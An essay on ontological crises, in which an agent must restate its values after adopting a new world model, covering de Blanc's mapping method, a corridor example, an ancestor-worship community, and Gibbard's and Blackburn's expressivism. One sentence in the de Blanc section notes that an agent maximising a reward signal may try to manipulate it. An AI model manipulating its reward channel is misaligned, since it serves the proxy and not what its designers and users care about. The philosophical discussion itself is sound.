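# Can anti-realists call a value translation mistaken? Gibbard's and Blackburn's accounts

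## Values defined in a model of the world that has been replaced

An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goals refer to things in one model of the world and it comes to believe another model in which those things may not appear. Something like this happens to a person who has lived to please God and then stops believing in God, or to a robot with orders to collect coins whose new model of the world contains only particles. To go on acting, the agent has to restate its goals in terms of the new model, and it can usually do so in more than one way.

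What could make one restatement of a goal right and another wrong? This is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Some philosophers think facts about value settle it. Others, including Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn, do without such facts but still want to call moral views correct or mistaken, as people ordinarily do. It is less clear whether their theories entitle them to call a restated goal mistaken, and the answer depends partly on what a restatement is.

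### De Blanc's method

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes the problem for agents with explicit goals. Each such agent has an *ontology*, the model of the world that determines which things and states it recognises. It also has a *utility function* U, which assigns a number to every state in the ontology, with higher numbers for the states the agent prefers. Suppose the agent replaces its ontology, O₀, with a new one, O₁, which it believes to be more accurate. U is defined only for states of O₀, so it assigns no numbers to states of O₁, and the agent cannot rank the outcomes of its actions.

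De Blanc describes an agent with a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In that model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so it is no longer clear which states meet the goal. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) gives a more everyday example, in which a robot collects spare change around its owner's house until a prankster "upgrades" its world model to modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes macroscopic objects with shapes and colours as input, so it throws an error when it receives particles, and the robot crashes.

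One way round the problem is to define the utility function over the agent's own perceptions, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, does this by maximising the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, makes the same point about human beings. He wants people he will never meet to actually be happy, whatever he comes to think about it. Such values attach to things that a person's world model posits, so a change of model can unsettle them.

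De Blanc's remedy is a map φ (phi) from the new ontology back to the old. To find the utility of a new state, the agent applies the old utility function U to the old state that φ assigns to it. The combined function is U∘φ ("U after φ"). If φ assigns several old states to one new state with different probabilities, the new state's utility is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities. U∘φ is an example of what may be called a *value translation*, a statement in a new ontology of values first stated in an old one.

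Everything now depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc lists three requirements:

1. φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that the names of the states make no difference.
2. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning that they have exactly the same structure under different names, φ should be the isomorphism that matches them up.
3. If the two models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

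He concedes that his second requirement may seem pointless, because an agent has no need to replace a model with another that has the same structure. But it matters as the limiting case of the third requirement. He reasons that both ontologies model the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other.

To turn "nearly an isomorphism" into a quantity, de Blanc considers only models with finitely many hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probabilities depend only on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the transition probabilities, and a matrix A lists the probabilities of each observation in each state. The two models can be compared because they share the same actions and observations, which de Blanc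 treats as fixed features of the agent's body.

The guiding idea is that each model should be able to do the other's predicting. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back with a second map, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about observations. De Blanc measures the gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure D of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and chooses the two maps that make the total smallest:

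Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The observation terms follow de Blanc's verbal description. His printed formula has an extra matrix in each of them, and the sizes then do not fit.)

### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on a toy problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it in place. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth location and 0 for the rest. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

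De Blanc's program looked for the two maps by hill-climbing, starting from random values and improving them step by step. This kind of search can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a point that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere, and the program did find several different optima. The table shows the φ from the best of ten runs. The last column applies this φ to the goal of standing at the second location from the left, which de Blanc does not consider.

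| New location | Old location under φ | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The ends of the longer corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the extra location in the middle divides almost evenly between the two old middle locations. This division doesn't affect the original goal, since both of those locations had utility 0, so the agent should walk to the right end of the longer corridor. The division does affect the other goal, because the new middle location counts as about half of what the agent wanted.

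The models match less closely than the tidy answer suggests. Suppose the agent stands at the new middle location and steps right. The new model puts it at location 4 with certainty. Going through the old model instead, on de Blanc's figures, gives location 4 a probability of only 0.36, location 5 about 0.50 and location 3 about 0.14. De Blanc's remark that translating a state there and back nearly recovers the original information is fair for the old locations, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85. The new middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result. Some loss is unavoidable because the old model has four locations and the new one has five.

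De Blanc supports the answer by observing that the translated utility "agrees with our intuitions". He had said beforehand that standing at the right end seemed the most plausible course, and that one might, at a stretch, defend standing one step short of it because the corridor is longer than expected. The second suggestion is less odd than it sounds. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one, and U, which only attaches numbers to locations, doesn't show which description the agent cared about. The method picks the right end because the observation "I am at the right end" occurs in both models. It would do so even for an agent that had cared about its distance from the left wall, because the formula for φ does not include U and so gives the same map for every goal.

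Checking by intuition also works only where people have a firm intuition. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for usually picking examples in which it is fairly obvious how human beings would want to resolve the crisis. It describes a scenario in which its author does not know what he would want. De Blanc calls his own method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies, and he hopes to start discussion of the subject rather than settle it.

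### Ancestors who turn out not to exist

In the corridor, there is still a right end, so something of the same general kind takes the place of what the agent valued. Other crises remove the valued thing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes ontological crises as cases in which objects we value turn out not to belong to "better" models of the world. It also notes that people can keep their values when their views about physics change radically, because they do not define those values at the level of fundamental physics. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space can still want a table. This is reassuring about things that turn out not to be *fundamental*, but a commenter on Dai's post pointed out that things that turn out not to be *real* look like a much harder problem.

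The usual human example is loss of faith. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to rationality and AI, describes a believer whose motivations suddenly become obsolete, perhaps even nonsense, and who must reconstruct a set of preferences to fit the new view of the world. Dai doubts that this is a severe crisis, because a world of gods, self, other people and matter differs by only one item from a world of self, other people and matter, a very small change compared with the step to a world of particles. That seems right as a comparison of ontologies, but the size of a change in ontology is a poor guide to the size of the change in values. If most of what a person cares about depends on gods, removing them from the person's view of the world disturbs nearly all of those values.

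In a LessWrong post, Wentworth asked what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. One commenter saw no problem, since a person can want ghosts to be happy if there are any while believing that there are none. Another agreed but changed the case. Suppose a belief system ultimately justifies almost everything as a way of making the ancestors happy, and relies on the belief that the ancestors are still around to be happy or sad. If the believers learn that the ancestors are not around, they can still want them to be happy if they exist, but that wish gives hardly any guidance about what to do next.

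Some invented detail makes the case easier to use. Say that the community tends its family graves, looks after its old people, keeps its promises and carries on a blood feud with a neighbouring clan that killed somebody's great-grandfather. It does all of this to please the ancestors. It also enjoys music, for no further reason. The participant listed four responses that real people might be tempted to make, to which the labels T1 to T4 are an addition:

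- **T1.** Give up the values that rested on ancestor worship, and pursue only the few that did not. The community keeps its music and drops the rest.
- **T2.** Value all the same things, but no longer on the basis of ancestor worship. Graves, old people, promises and feud all remain, now for their own sake.
- **T3.** Value all the same things, with a more abstract notion of "making the ancestors happy" that does not require them to be around. The community might now think of itself as honouring their memory.
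- **T4.** Value mostly the same things, but revise those places where ancestor worship was distorting the community's view of what is valuable. Care for the old stays, and the feud perhaps goes.

De Blanc does not discuss cases like this, but his method would apply roughly as follows. The new model has states in which the living tend the graves and no ancestors exist. The old state with the most similar predictions about everything the living can do and see is one in which they tend the graves and the ancestors are content. If φ maps the new state to that one, U∘φ gives it a high utility, and the community should go on tending graves. By the same reasoning, it should continue the feud. T2 and T3 also support this conduct, and the method gives no basis for choosing between them, because it assigns each state a number without explaining why the state is good. The method is unlikely to support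 T4, because a map chosen for predictive fit cannot mark some of the old values as distortions.

### Fidelity and merit

Someone who calls a value translation mistaken may mean either that it misrepresents what the agent valued or that the agent should not hold the resulting values, whatever it valued before. The first complaint is about *fidelity* and the second is about *merit*.

A translation of values can be faithful and still have no merit. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, a paper on which values to give AI systems, Michael Dale and Bradford Saad argue that it is far from obvious that human preferences are the right target, and note that some people are sociopaths and sadists. Suppose a sadist thinks of pain as a disturbance of the soul, then comes to believe that there are no souls, only nervous systems. He accurately restates his goal in terms of nervous systems and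 goes on hurting people. His translation need not be faulty as a translation. Now suppose instead that losing his belief in the soul shakes him so much that he comes to want to relieve pain. His new values are better than his old ones but a very poor translation of them.

The ancestor community shows the same contrast in a milder form. T2 keeps the feud, which counts in favour of its fidelity, though most people would count it against its merit. T4 gives up some fidelity for merit. T1 may do badly on both, since it abandons the care of the old along with the feud. Fidelity itself is not simple to measure, because T2 preserves what the community did but discards its reason, while T3 keeps a thinner version of the reason. Whether that version is still the same value depends on what the community's words meant.

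The distinction limits what any technical method can show. De Blanc's φ is a proposal about fidelity, and even a perfected version would leave open whether the community ought to continue the feud. T4 includes a judgement of merit, because saying that ancestor worship was "distorting" the community's view implies that some of its old values were wrong. Metaethical theories disagree most sharply about judgements of merit.

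### Realists, anti-realists and the question

*Moral realism* is the view that there are facts about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. For a realist, whether the community ought to continue the feud is a factual question, like how many locations the corridor has, so a translation that gets the answer wrong is mistaken even if everyone in the community is happy with it.

*Anti-realism* is the view that there are no such facts. It covers positions that otherwise have little in common. Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims are trying to state such facts and always fail, and subjectivists hold that moral claims report the speaker's own attitudes.

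Gibbard and Blackburn both defend *expressivism*, a form of anti-realism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, expressivists hold that ethical claims express states of mind other than beliefs, such as desires, commitments and attitudes for or against something, and that these states give the claims their meaning. In Gibbard's version, *norm-expressivism*, judging an act rational means expressing one's acceptance of norms that permit it.

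*Quasi-realism* is Blackburn's project of showing that an expressivist may speak of moral truth, error and knowledge just as a realist does. He starts from attitudes and tries to explain why people argue about ethics as though there were something to get right. If the project succeeds, the way people talk about moral mistakes is no evidence for realism.

Expressing an attitude is different from reporting one, and the difference matters for the ancestor community. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, an early defender of this family of views, saw problems with treating "torture is wrong" as a report that the speaker disapproves of torture. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two people who only describe their own feelings do not disagree, and if wrongness were just a matter of people's attitudes, a popular vote could settle moral questions. Suppose one member of the community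 says "T2 is a mistake" and another says "T2 is right". If each were reporting an attitude, both could be telling the truth. Expressivists say instead that the two conflict, as people do when one is for a course of action and the other is against it.

But two people can have conflicting attitudes without either being mistaken, and a realist will suspect that an expressivist can find only this kind of conflict in the dispute over T2. Dai gives the suspicion some support on different grounds. He observes that evolution put human world models together piecemeal, and that there may be no translation scheme principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness. One of his commenters expected the opposite problem, that too few constraints would leave too many acceptable translations. In either case, someone who denies that there are independent facts about value seems to have nothing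 left to appeal to when members of the community disagree.

Can Gibbard or Blackburn say that one of T1 to T4 is mistaken on its merits, and mean more than that they are against it? A satisfactory answer would have to allow that the whole community could be content with a translation and still be wrong, and that the person judging the translation could be wrong too. Neither philosopher developed his theory to address ontological crises, so applying their views to the ancestor community extends them beyond the cases they discuss.

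## When a value counts as the same value after the change

Anyone who calls T2 faithful to the community's old values, or T4 unfaithful, must have some view about when a value in new terms is still the same value. Suppose the community's members call an act *due* when they think it will please the ancestors, and that they generally do what they agree is due. Every custom they keep up for the ancestors' sake is due, including the feud, but music is not. After the change, the members still use "due", or some successor to it, and the question is whether they mean the same thing by it.

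There are two obvious tests for whether two value words mean the same thing. The *property test* is whether they pick out the same property, and the *role test* is whether they play the same part in guiding what people do. The tests give the same result for most words that people use to run their lives, but the results differ when two groups use a word to guide action in the same way but apply it to very different things. Philosophers have invented several such cases.

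### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book. The book gives the islanders' equivalent of the English word "good", which by coincidence is also "good". The book is accurate, because the islanders, like English speakers, use their word as the most general term of commendation. When the missionary calls someone good, the islanders understand that he is commending that person, but his choices surprise them. He commends people who are meek and gentle, while they commend people who are bold and take more scalps than average.

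When the missionary says that gentle people are good and the islanders deny it, they plainly disagree, and the missionary can use the word to try to convert them. They would not be disagreeing if "good" merely described the people each group applies it to. The English word would then mean something like "gentle" and the islanders' word something like "rich in scalps", so each side would be making a true statement about a different quality. Hare concluded that the two words share a commending use. He accepted that "good" also describes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that anyone who calls a thing good implies that it has certain non-moral properties, which vary with context while the commendation stays constant.

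### Moral Twin Earth

Defenders of the property test have a good answer to Hare. People can refer to a property without being able to describe it correctly. Physicists with radically different views about electrons were all talking about electrons, because their use of the word responded to electrons. In the same way, the missionary and the islanders might both refer to a single property, goodness, even though at least one side has false beliefs about it.

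Richard Boyd and David Brink, two American moral realists, developed this idea. For Boyd, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognising instances of the property and deferring to experts. Brink suggested that moral properties are those that bear on human survival and flourishing. If both are right, there are moral facts that science could investigate and that people can get wrong.

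Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* that this theory leads to the relativism it was meant to avoid. Their best-known example is Moral Twin Earth, a planet whose inhabitants are much like us and use moral words that sound like ours.

1. For each moral word, a single natural property causally regulates the way human beings use it.
2. The word refers to the property that regulates its use.
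3. On Earth, the property that regulates "right" is the one described by some consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their outcomes. On Moral Twin Earth, it is the one described by a deontological theory, which judges acts by duties that outcomes do not override.
4. So "right" refers to different properties on the two planets and differs in meaning. It is like "water" in Hilary Putnam's original Twin Earth story, where the stuff in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemical composition, so that the word there refers to something else.
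5. But if people from the two planets met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about right and wrong, and they would be disagreeing.
6. So premises 1 and 2 cannot both be true of moral words.

Premise 3 is a stipulation. Horgan and Timmons grant for the sake of argument that human beings would converge on one moral theory, but they don't believe it. The argument depends mainly on premise 5, which rests on intuition. They treat such intuitions as evidence about meaning, as a linguist treats a speaker's sense of what is grammatical, and they accept that this evidence could be outweighed. To show that the problem also arises on Earth, they cite Putnam's account of his dispute with a colleague who thought all government spending on welfare morally impermissible. Both men had thought hard, and more thought seemed unlikely to bring them to agree. If different properties regulated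 their moral words, premise 2 would imply that they had been talking past each other.

One reply applies the two tests to different judgements. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) proposes combining realism about moral judgements with expressivism about "the last ought before action". On this view, an Earthling who calls a lie right and a Twin Earthling who calls it wrong may both be speaking truly, each about the property that regulates the word on their own planet. But each still has to decide whether to tell the lie, and the final "ought" expresses that decision, so the conflict is between their decisions. The paper also argues that the example loses its force once it is described in full. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018) instead argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the example because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference.

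The divided reply keeps the property test for "right" and "wrong" but gives it up for the phrase that matters most to someone deciding what to do, "what I ought to do, all things considered". For that phrase, sameness of meaning depends on role.

### The hand-clasper

Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, argue that the role test also faces a difficulty in Gibbard's account of "the thing to do", which descends from Hare's. As they read him, a word means the same as "the thing to do" if the speaker uses it to express plans. They imagine Andy, whose only intrinsic plan is to maximise hand-clasping. He uses the word "zing" to express his plans, so on Gibbard's account "zing" means "the thing to do".

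Gibbard also holds that some natural property constitutes being the thing to do, and that the word refers to it whoever is speaking. If that property turns out to be the promotion of human flourishing, then Andy has been referring to human flourishing all along when he says "zing", although nothing in his beliefs, habits or history with the word suggests this. Schroeter and Schroeter find it far more natural to say that "zing" refers to maximising hand-clasping.

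The example is stronger evidence against Gibbard's claim about reference than against the role test. Someone who tells Andy "there are better things to do with your life" seems to be contradicting him, and the role test explains why. Still, "zing" is harder to hear as an evaluative word than the islanders' "good", probably because the islanders praise each other, give reasons and can be argued with, whereas Andy has only a plan. If so, the relevant role includes not only expressing plans but also the questions people ask when they are unsure what to do.

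### How the tests rank the four translations

None of these writers discusses a case like the ancestor community's. Applying the property test requires deciding which property "due" picked out. The members would have said it was the property of pleasing the ancestors. If they were right, nothing is due now and nothing ever was, since there was nobody to please. T1 is then the faithful response, because the community keeps the word's meaning, finds that the word applies to nothing, and stops doing the things it did only because they were due. Under the other three responses, the community keeps up practices that seemed due only because of a false belief, and under T2 and T3 it can go on calling them due only by giving the word a new meaning.

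Boyd's approach gives another answer. The pleasure of non-existent ancestors cannot have regulated anyone's use of "due", so something else did. Suppose the customs lasted because most of them kept people fed and on good terms, while the feud killed people and achieved nothing. If "due" referred to whatever keeps the community going, grave-tending might have been due, caring for the old certainly was, and the feud never was. The members were then mistaken about the feud in their own terms, and T4 corrects the mistake. T4's judgement of merit has become a judgement about what "due" referred to. But Boyd also requires that what people say with the word should tend to become approximately true of the property, and these people mainly said that due acts pleased the ancestors. A strict reader of that condition could conclude that the word referred to nothing, which leads back to T1.

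To apply the role test, we need to describe what the word did. Members used it to settle what to do, and when they were unsure, they asked what the ancestors wanted. Under T1, the word no longer settles anything. T2 keeps the word attached to the same conduct but gives members nothing to ask when, say, a promise to a neighbour conflicts with the feud. T3 supplies a replacement question, whether an act would honour the ancestors' memory. T4 keeps the word in use but removes one item from the list, and on the role test this is a change of mind about what is due. The members who want to keep the feud disagree with those who want to end it, as the islanders disagreed with the missionary, and both sides mean the same thing by "due".

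| Translation | Property test, if "due" meant pleasing the ancestors | Property test, if "due" referred to what kept the community going | Role test |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Best: nothing is due | Worst: drops things that are due | Worst: the word no longer guides anything |
| T2 | Poor | Good, except for the feud | Good, but hard cases have no deciding question |
| T3 | Poor | Good, except for the feud | Best: keeps the conduct and a version of the question |
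| T4 | Poor | Best | Good: the feud is a change of mind |

T1 moves from first place to last, and the other three translations also change places. The ranking also depends on which word is tested. If the role test is applied to the community's most general expression for what to do, all four translations pass, because even people who have kept only their music must decide how to spend their days. At that level, the test doesn't limit what a faithful translation may recommend, and only guarantees that people who recommend different things are disagreeing.

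### Gibbard on meaning as normative

Gibbard's *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) suggests that which test is right for "due" is a normative question rather than a factual one. As Paul Boghossian sets it out in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited* (2022), Gibbard's claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak thesis is that statements about meaning imply statements about what one ought to do or believe, without further normative assumptions. The strong thesis adds that meaning can be completely defined by combining normative concepts with naturalistic ones, the sort that science uses. Gibbard accepts both. The theses concern the *concept* of meaning, and he thinks the property that gives a word its meaning may be entirely natural.

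Gibbard's main example is the word "nothing". Nobody ought to combine the belief that snow is white with the belief that nothing is. The rule holds even if a demon threatens to destroy the world unless someone believes both, because the "ought" is an idealised one that ignores the consequences of holding a belief and the limits of human reasoning. Gibbard holds that such oughts make up the logic of the word, so anyone who states what "nothing" means is already committed to them.

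Boghossian replies that the example concerns two beliefs, not a word, and that the rule against holding both can come from the nature of belief. Anyone who has good enough evidence for something ought to believe it, and everyone has such evidence that snow cannot be white if nothing is. Besides, the same content can be believed, hoped or desired, and different norms, if any, apply in each case. It seems more sensible to trace the norms to the attitudes than to the content they share.

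In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard answers that the norm attaches to the combination of an attitude and a content, and a theorist has to choose where to locate it. He locates it in the content. He starts with beliefs, identified by what one ought to believe given what else one believes, and explains other attitudes by their relation to beliefs. To intend to dance, for example, is to intend that the belief "I am about to dance" should come true. He claims that this gives an informative way to tell contents apart, which is a reason to prefer his arrangement but does not show that Boghossian's fails. His account is also least developed for attitudes like desire, which matter most for value translation because values seem closer to desires than to beliefs. Gibbard works out the case of intention and says only that he suspects the rest will follow.

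Gibbard's reply bears most directly on ontological crises where it discusses physics. Newtonian physicists used the word "mass" for what they thought was a single quantity. Einstein's special relativity has two candidates for it, rest mass and relativistic mass, which differ for moving objects. Gibbard has heard knowledgeable people say firmly that the Newtonians meant one or the other. Paul Horwich (2022), in *Obligations of Meaning*, defends a naturalistic view on which a word's meaning consists in a basic tendency to accept certain sentences containing it, and he holds that the old word is indeterminate when applied to relativity. Gibbard interprets all these opinions as advice. On his account, people who say that the Newtonians meant rest mass are taking a view about which Newtonian sentences to accept if one spoke that language and the world were relativistic. Calling the word indeterminate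 amounts to advice not to settle the matter. Gibbard thinks this may be good advice, and that the sensible course for a Newtonian is to change the language: "Forget what we meant before!"

If Gibbard is right, "T3 keeps the meaning of 'due'" is a claim of the same kind. Someone who makes it thinks that a speaker of the old language who learns that there are no ancestors around to please ought to go on calling grave-tending due, because it honours their memory. A supporter of T1 thinks the speaker ought to stop. The two might agree about everything the community ever said and everything that caused its customs, and still disagree about this. If Horwich is right instead, the question is about the community's verbal habits, and those habits may not settle it. Either way, a neutral study of the old language might not single out one faithful translation.

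On this view, a translation can still be faithful without being good. One can hold that a speaker of the old language ought to call the feud due, given what the word means, and also that nobody ought to carry on the feud. The first "ought" concerns which sentences to accept and the second concerns what to do, and the earlier example of the sadist shows that the two can differ greatly. But both are normative, so an expressivist who calls a translation unfaithful, and not just unwelcome, needs an account of how a normative judgement can be mistaken, as does one who calls it wrong.

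## Gibbard's pairs of worlds and norms

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard tries to explain normative thought and talk as part of nature. He asks what state of mind people are in when they judge something rational, not what fact would make the judgement true. His first answer is that they accept a system of norms that permits it. Moral judgements are a special case. To call an act wrong is roughly to say that it would be rational for whoever did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it.

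*Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (Sinnott-Armstrong 1993) separates two claims in this theory. The positive claim is that normative judgements express a special state of mind, and the negative claim is that they do not state normative facts. Someone could accept the positive claim and still think there are normative facts, so Gibbard needs a separate argument for the negative one.

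### Accepting a norm

Gibbard defines accepting a norm as being in whatever state of mind gives rise to both *avowal* and *normative governance*. Avowal is a tendency to speak up for the norm when people discuss what to do, think or feel in situations they are not currently in. They must speak without censoring themselves, but they expect one another to be consistent. Normative governance is the influence of such discussions on people when they meet the situation. A woman who smokes out of habit need not accept any norm about smoking. People who conclude in discussion that they ought to give to famine relief, and give for that reason when the next famine comes, are governed by a norm.

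A member of the ancestor community therefore accepts a norm requiring her to tend the graves if she would defend it in an open discussion of, say, a cousin who has moved away, and if such discussions help motivate her to tend them. She can accept the norm and still sometimes stay at home, since Gibbard allows that people can act against norms they accept. He interprets Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants followed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks, as an example of this.

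### Pairing worlds with norms

The simple theory has trouble with sentences that contain a normative claim as a part. A visitor who thinks the rites at the graves are pointless can agree that if the rites are required, teaching them to the children is required, without accepting any norm that requires the rites. But someone who accepts both this conditional and "the rites are required" can infer that teaching them is required, and the inference is valid only if "the rites are required" means the same in both places. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Gibbard conceded that this problem, and others about ignorance and communication, called for "a substantial transformation" of his analysis.

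The transformed theory uses what Gibbard calls *factual-normative worlds*. Each is a pair (w, n), in which w is a complete way the facts might be and n is a complete system of norms. A system contains norms that forbid, require and permit things, along with rankings that settle conflicts between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics*, a complete system classes every possible piece of human behaviour as forbidden, obligatory or indifferent. Someone whose opinions matched a single pair would have a view on every question of fact and every question of what to do. Nobody does, so Gibbard represents a person's opinions by the set of all pairs that the person has not ruled out.

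To find out whether a normative judgement S holds in (w, n), replace each normative word in it with a version that refers to n. "The rites are required" becomes "the rites are required according to n". The new sentence, Sₙ, is purely factual, since anyone can work out what a system of norms requires in given circumstances without accepting it. S holds in (w, n) if and only if Sₙ is true in w. The content of S is then the set of pairs in which it holds, and to make the judgement is to rule out all the others. The logical words work as follows:

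- "Not S" leaves open exactly the pairs that S rules out.
- "S and T" leaves open the pairs that S and T both leave open.
- "If S, then T" rules out only the pairs in which S holds and T does not.
- An argument is valid if its premises together rule out every pair that its conclusion rules out.

In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, the premise "it is wrong to kill" rules out every pair in which killing is not wrong. The premise "if it is wrong to kill, it is wrong to pay someone to kill" rules out every pair in which killing is wrong but paying someone to kill is not. Together they rule out every pair in which paying someone to kill is not wrong, so it follows that paying someone to kill is wrong. "Wrong" has the same meaning throughout, because it contributes to the set of pairs in the same way whether or not the speaker is condemning anything.

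### Two worlds and two norms

The ancestor community gives a small example, though Gibbard does not discuss such a case. Suppose there are only two possible worlds and two systems of norms. In w₁ the ancestors survive and can be pleased or displeased, and in w₂ they do not survive. According to n₁, rites are owed only to those they can affect. According to n₂, rites are owed as a family tradition, whether or not they affect anyone. (Both systems would have to cover everything else in life, but they can agree about the rest.) The table shows whether the rites are required in each pair.

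| | n₁: owed only to those who can be affected | n₂: owed as family tradition |
|---|---|---|
| w₁: the ancestors survive | Required | Required |
| w₂: the ancestors do not survive | Not required | Required |

"The rites are required" rules out only (w₂, n₁) and leaves the other three pairs open. Both n₁ and n₂ require the rites in w₁, so a member who is sure that the ancestors survive can make this judgement all her life without choosing between n₁ and n₂. "The rites are not required" leaves only (w₂, n₁) open.

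In the argument "if the ancestors do not survive, the rites are not required; they do not survive; so the rites are not required", the conditional premise rules out (w₂, n₂), and the factual premise rules out both pairs that contain w₁. Only (w₂, n₁) remains, and the rites are not required there. The sets of pairs combine in the same way even though one premise is factual and the other is normative.

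If the community learns that the ancestors do not survive, that rules out the top row and leaves two pairs. These have the same facts, so only the norm is left to settle. Members who accept n₁ will give up the rites, as in T1, and members who accept n₂ will keep them, as in T2 or T3. The theory represents their disagreement by the fact that the two groups' opinions have no pair in common.

The members' earlier opinions may have settled the matter. Someone who was unsure whether the ancestors survived, but thought the rites were required either way, had ruled out (w₂, n₁), so the news leaves her with (w₂, n₂). Someone who was certain that the ancestors survived had ruled out the bottom row. The news rules out the top row, so no pairs remain. She has to reopen some of the pairs she had ruled out, and the theory has no rule for which ones. If the ancestors were her only reason for the rites,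 she will presumably reopen (w₂, n₁).

Inconsistency is one kind of mistake that is easy to identify. A member who says that the ancestors do not survive, that rites are owed only to those who can be affected, and that the rites are still required has ruled out every pair. Anyone can point this out, whatever norms they accept. A realist can add that the member's judgements cannot all be true. Gibbard cannot explain the mistake that way in 1990, because he denies that normative judgements are true or false. He says instead that people who contradict themselves risk dropping out of normative discussion, or no longer being taken seriously in it, and that we need the benefits of such discussion. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that he doesn't stop talking to his boss or a friend because their views are inconsistent, and that inconsistency even seems necessary for success in politics. Something is still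 wrong with the views in these cases. An expressivist probably does better to say that normative judgements are for settling what to do, and that someone who thinks the rites are both required and not required has not settled whether to go to the graveside.

This explanation depends on what state of mind "ruling out" is, which is hard to say because of a problem with negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* distinguishes three ways to negate "Fred believes that murdering is wrong": he does not believe that it is wrong, he believes that not murdering is wrong, or he believes that murdering is not wrong. If the original belief is just disapproval of murdering, it can be negated in only two ways. Fred may not disapprove of murdering, or he may disapprove of not murdering, and neither is the belief that murdering is not wrong.

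Gibbard's pairs distinguish the three attitudes. A member with no view about the rites leaves open some pairs in which they are required and some in which they are not, while a member who thinks they are not required has ruled out the pairs in which they are. Silk (2015), in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, accepts that the formal theory can represent this difference, but thinks an expressivist still has to explain why the two people's attitudes correspond to different sets of pairs. If the explanation is that one of them *believes* the rites are optional, it assumes the kind of belief that expressivists set out to explain. This problem would arise in the community, since members who are undecided about the rites and members who think them optional may behave alike for years.

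### A new fact and a new ontology

The table can accommodate the loss of the ancestors because w₂ could be described in the old terms. A believer who is certain that the ancestors survive still understands what it would be for them not to survive, and n₁ covers that possibility. In this respect, learning that the ancestors are gone is like learning any other fact.

Suppose the community comes to believe in a world, w₃, that the old terms do not fit. It has no separate persons, but a single family life that runs through the generations. The living and the dead are parts of this family life, much as a river has an upper and a lower course, and the rites affect it. Whether the ancestors survive in w₃ is unclear, because the old model treated an ancestor as an individual who either was or was not still around. In w₃ the family life is around, but there are no individuals, living or dead.

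The system n₁ requires rites for "those who can be affected". The family life can be affected, but n₁ does not settle whether it is one of "those". The sentence "the rites are required according to n₁" is therefore neither true nor false in w₃, so the judgement neither holds nor fails in (w₃, n₁). The system n₂ avoids this problem because w₃ still contains a family with traditions. Whether a norm still applies after a change of ontology depends on which words it uses, and a community cannot know in advance which of its words will still apply.

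A comparison with conversation helps to separate the two kinds of change. *Expressivism by force* (Yalcin 2016) describes a standard model in which the state of a conversation includes a set of possible worlds the speakers have left open. Asserting that it is raining removes the worlds in which it is not. Asking whether it is raining removes no worlds, but makes the difference between rain and no rain matter to the conversation. Learning that the ancestors are gone is like hearing an assertion, while coming to believe in w₃ is more like hearing a question, because it brings in a distinction the community had never drawn, between the survival of individuals and the survival of a family life. The comparison is imperfect, because a question divides up worlds already in the set, while w₃ does not seem to have been in the community's set at all.

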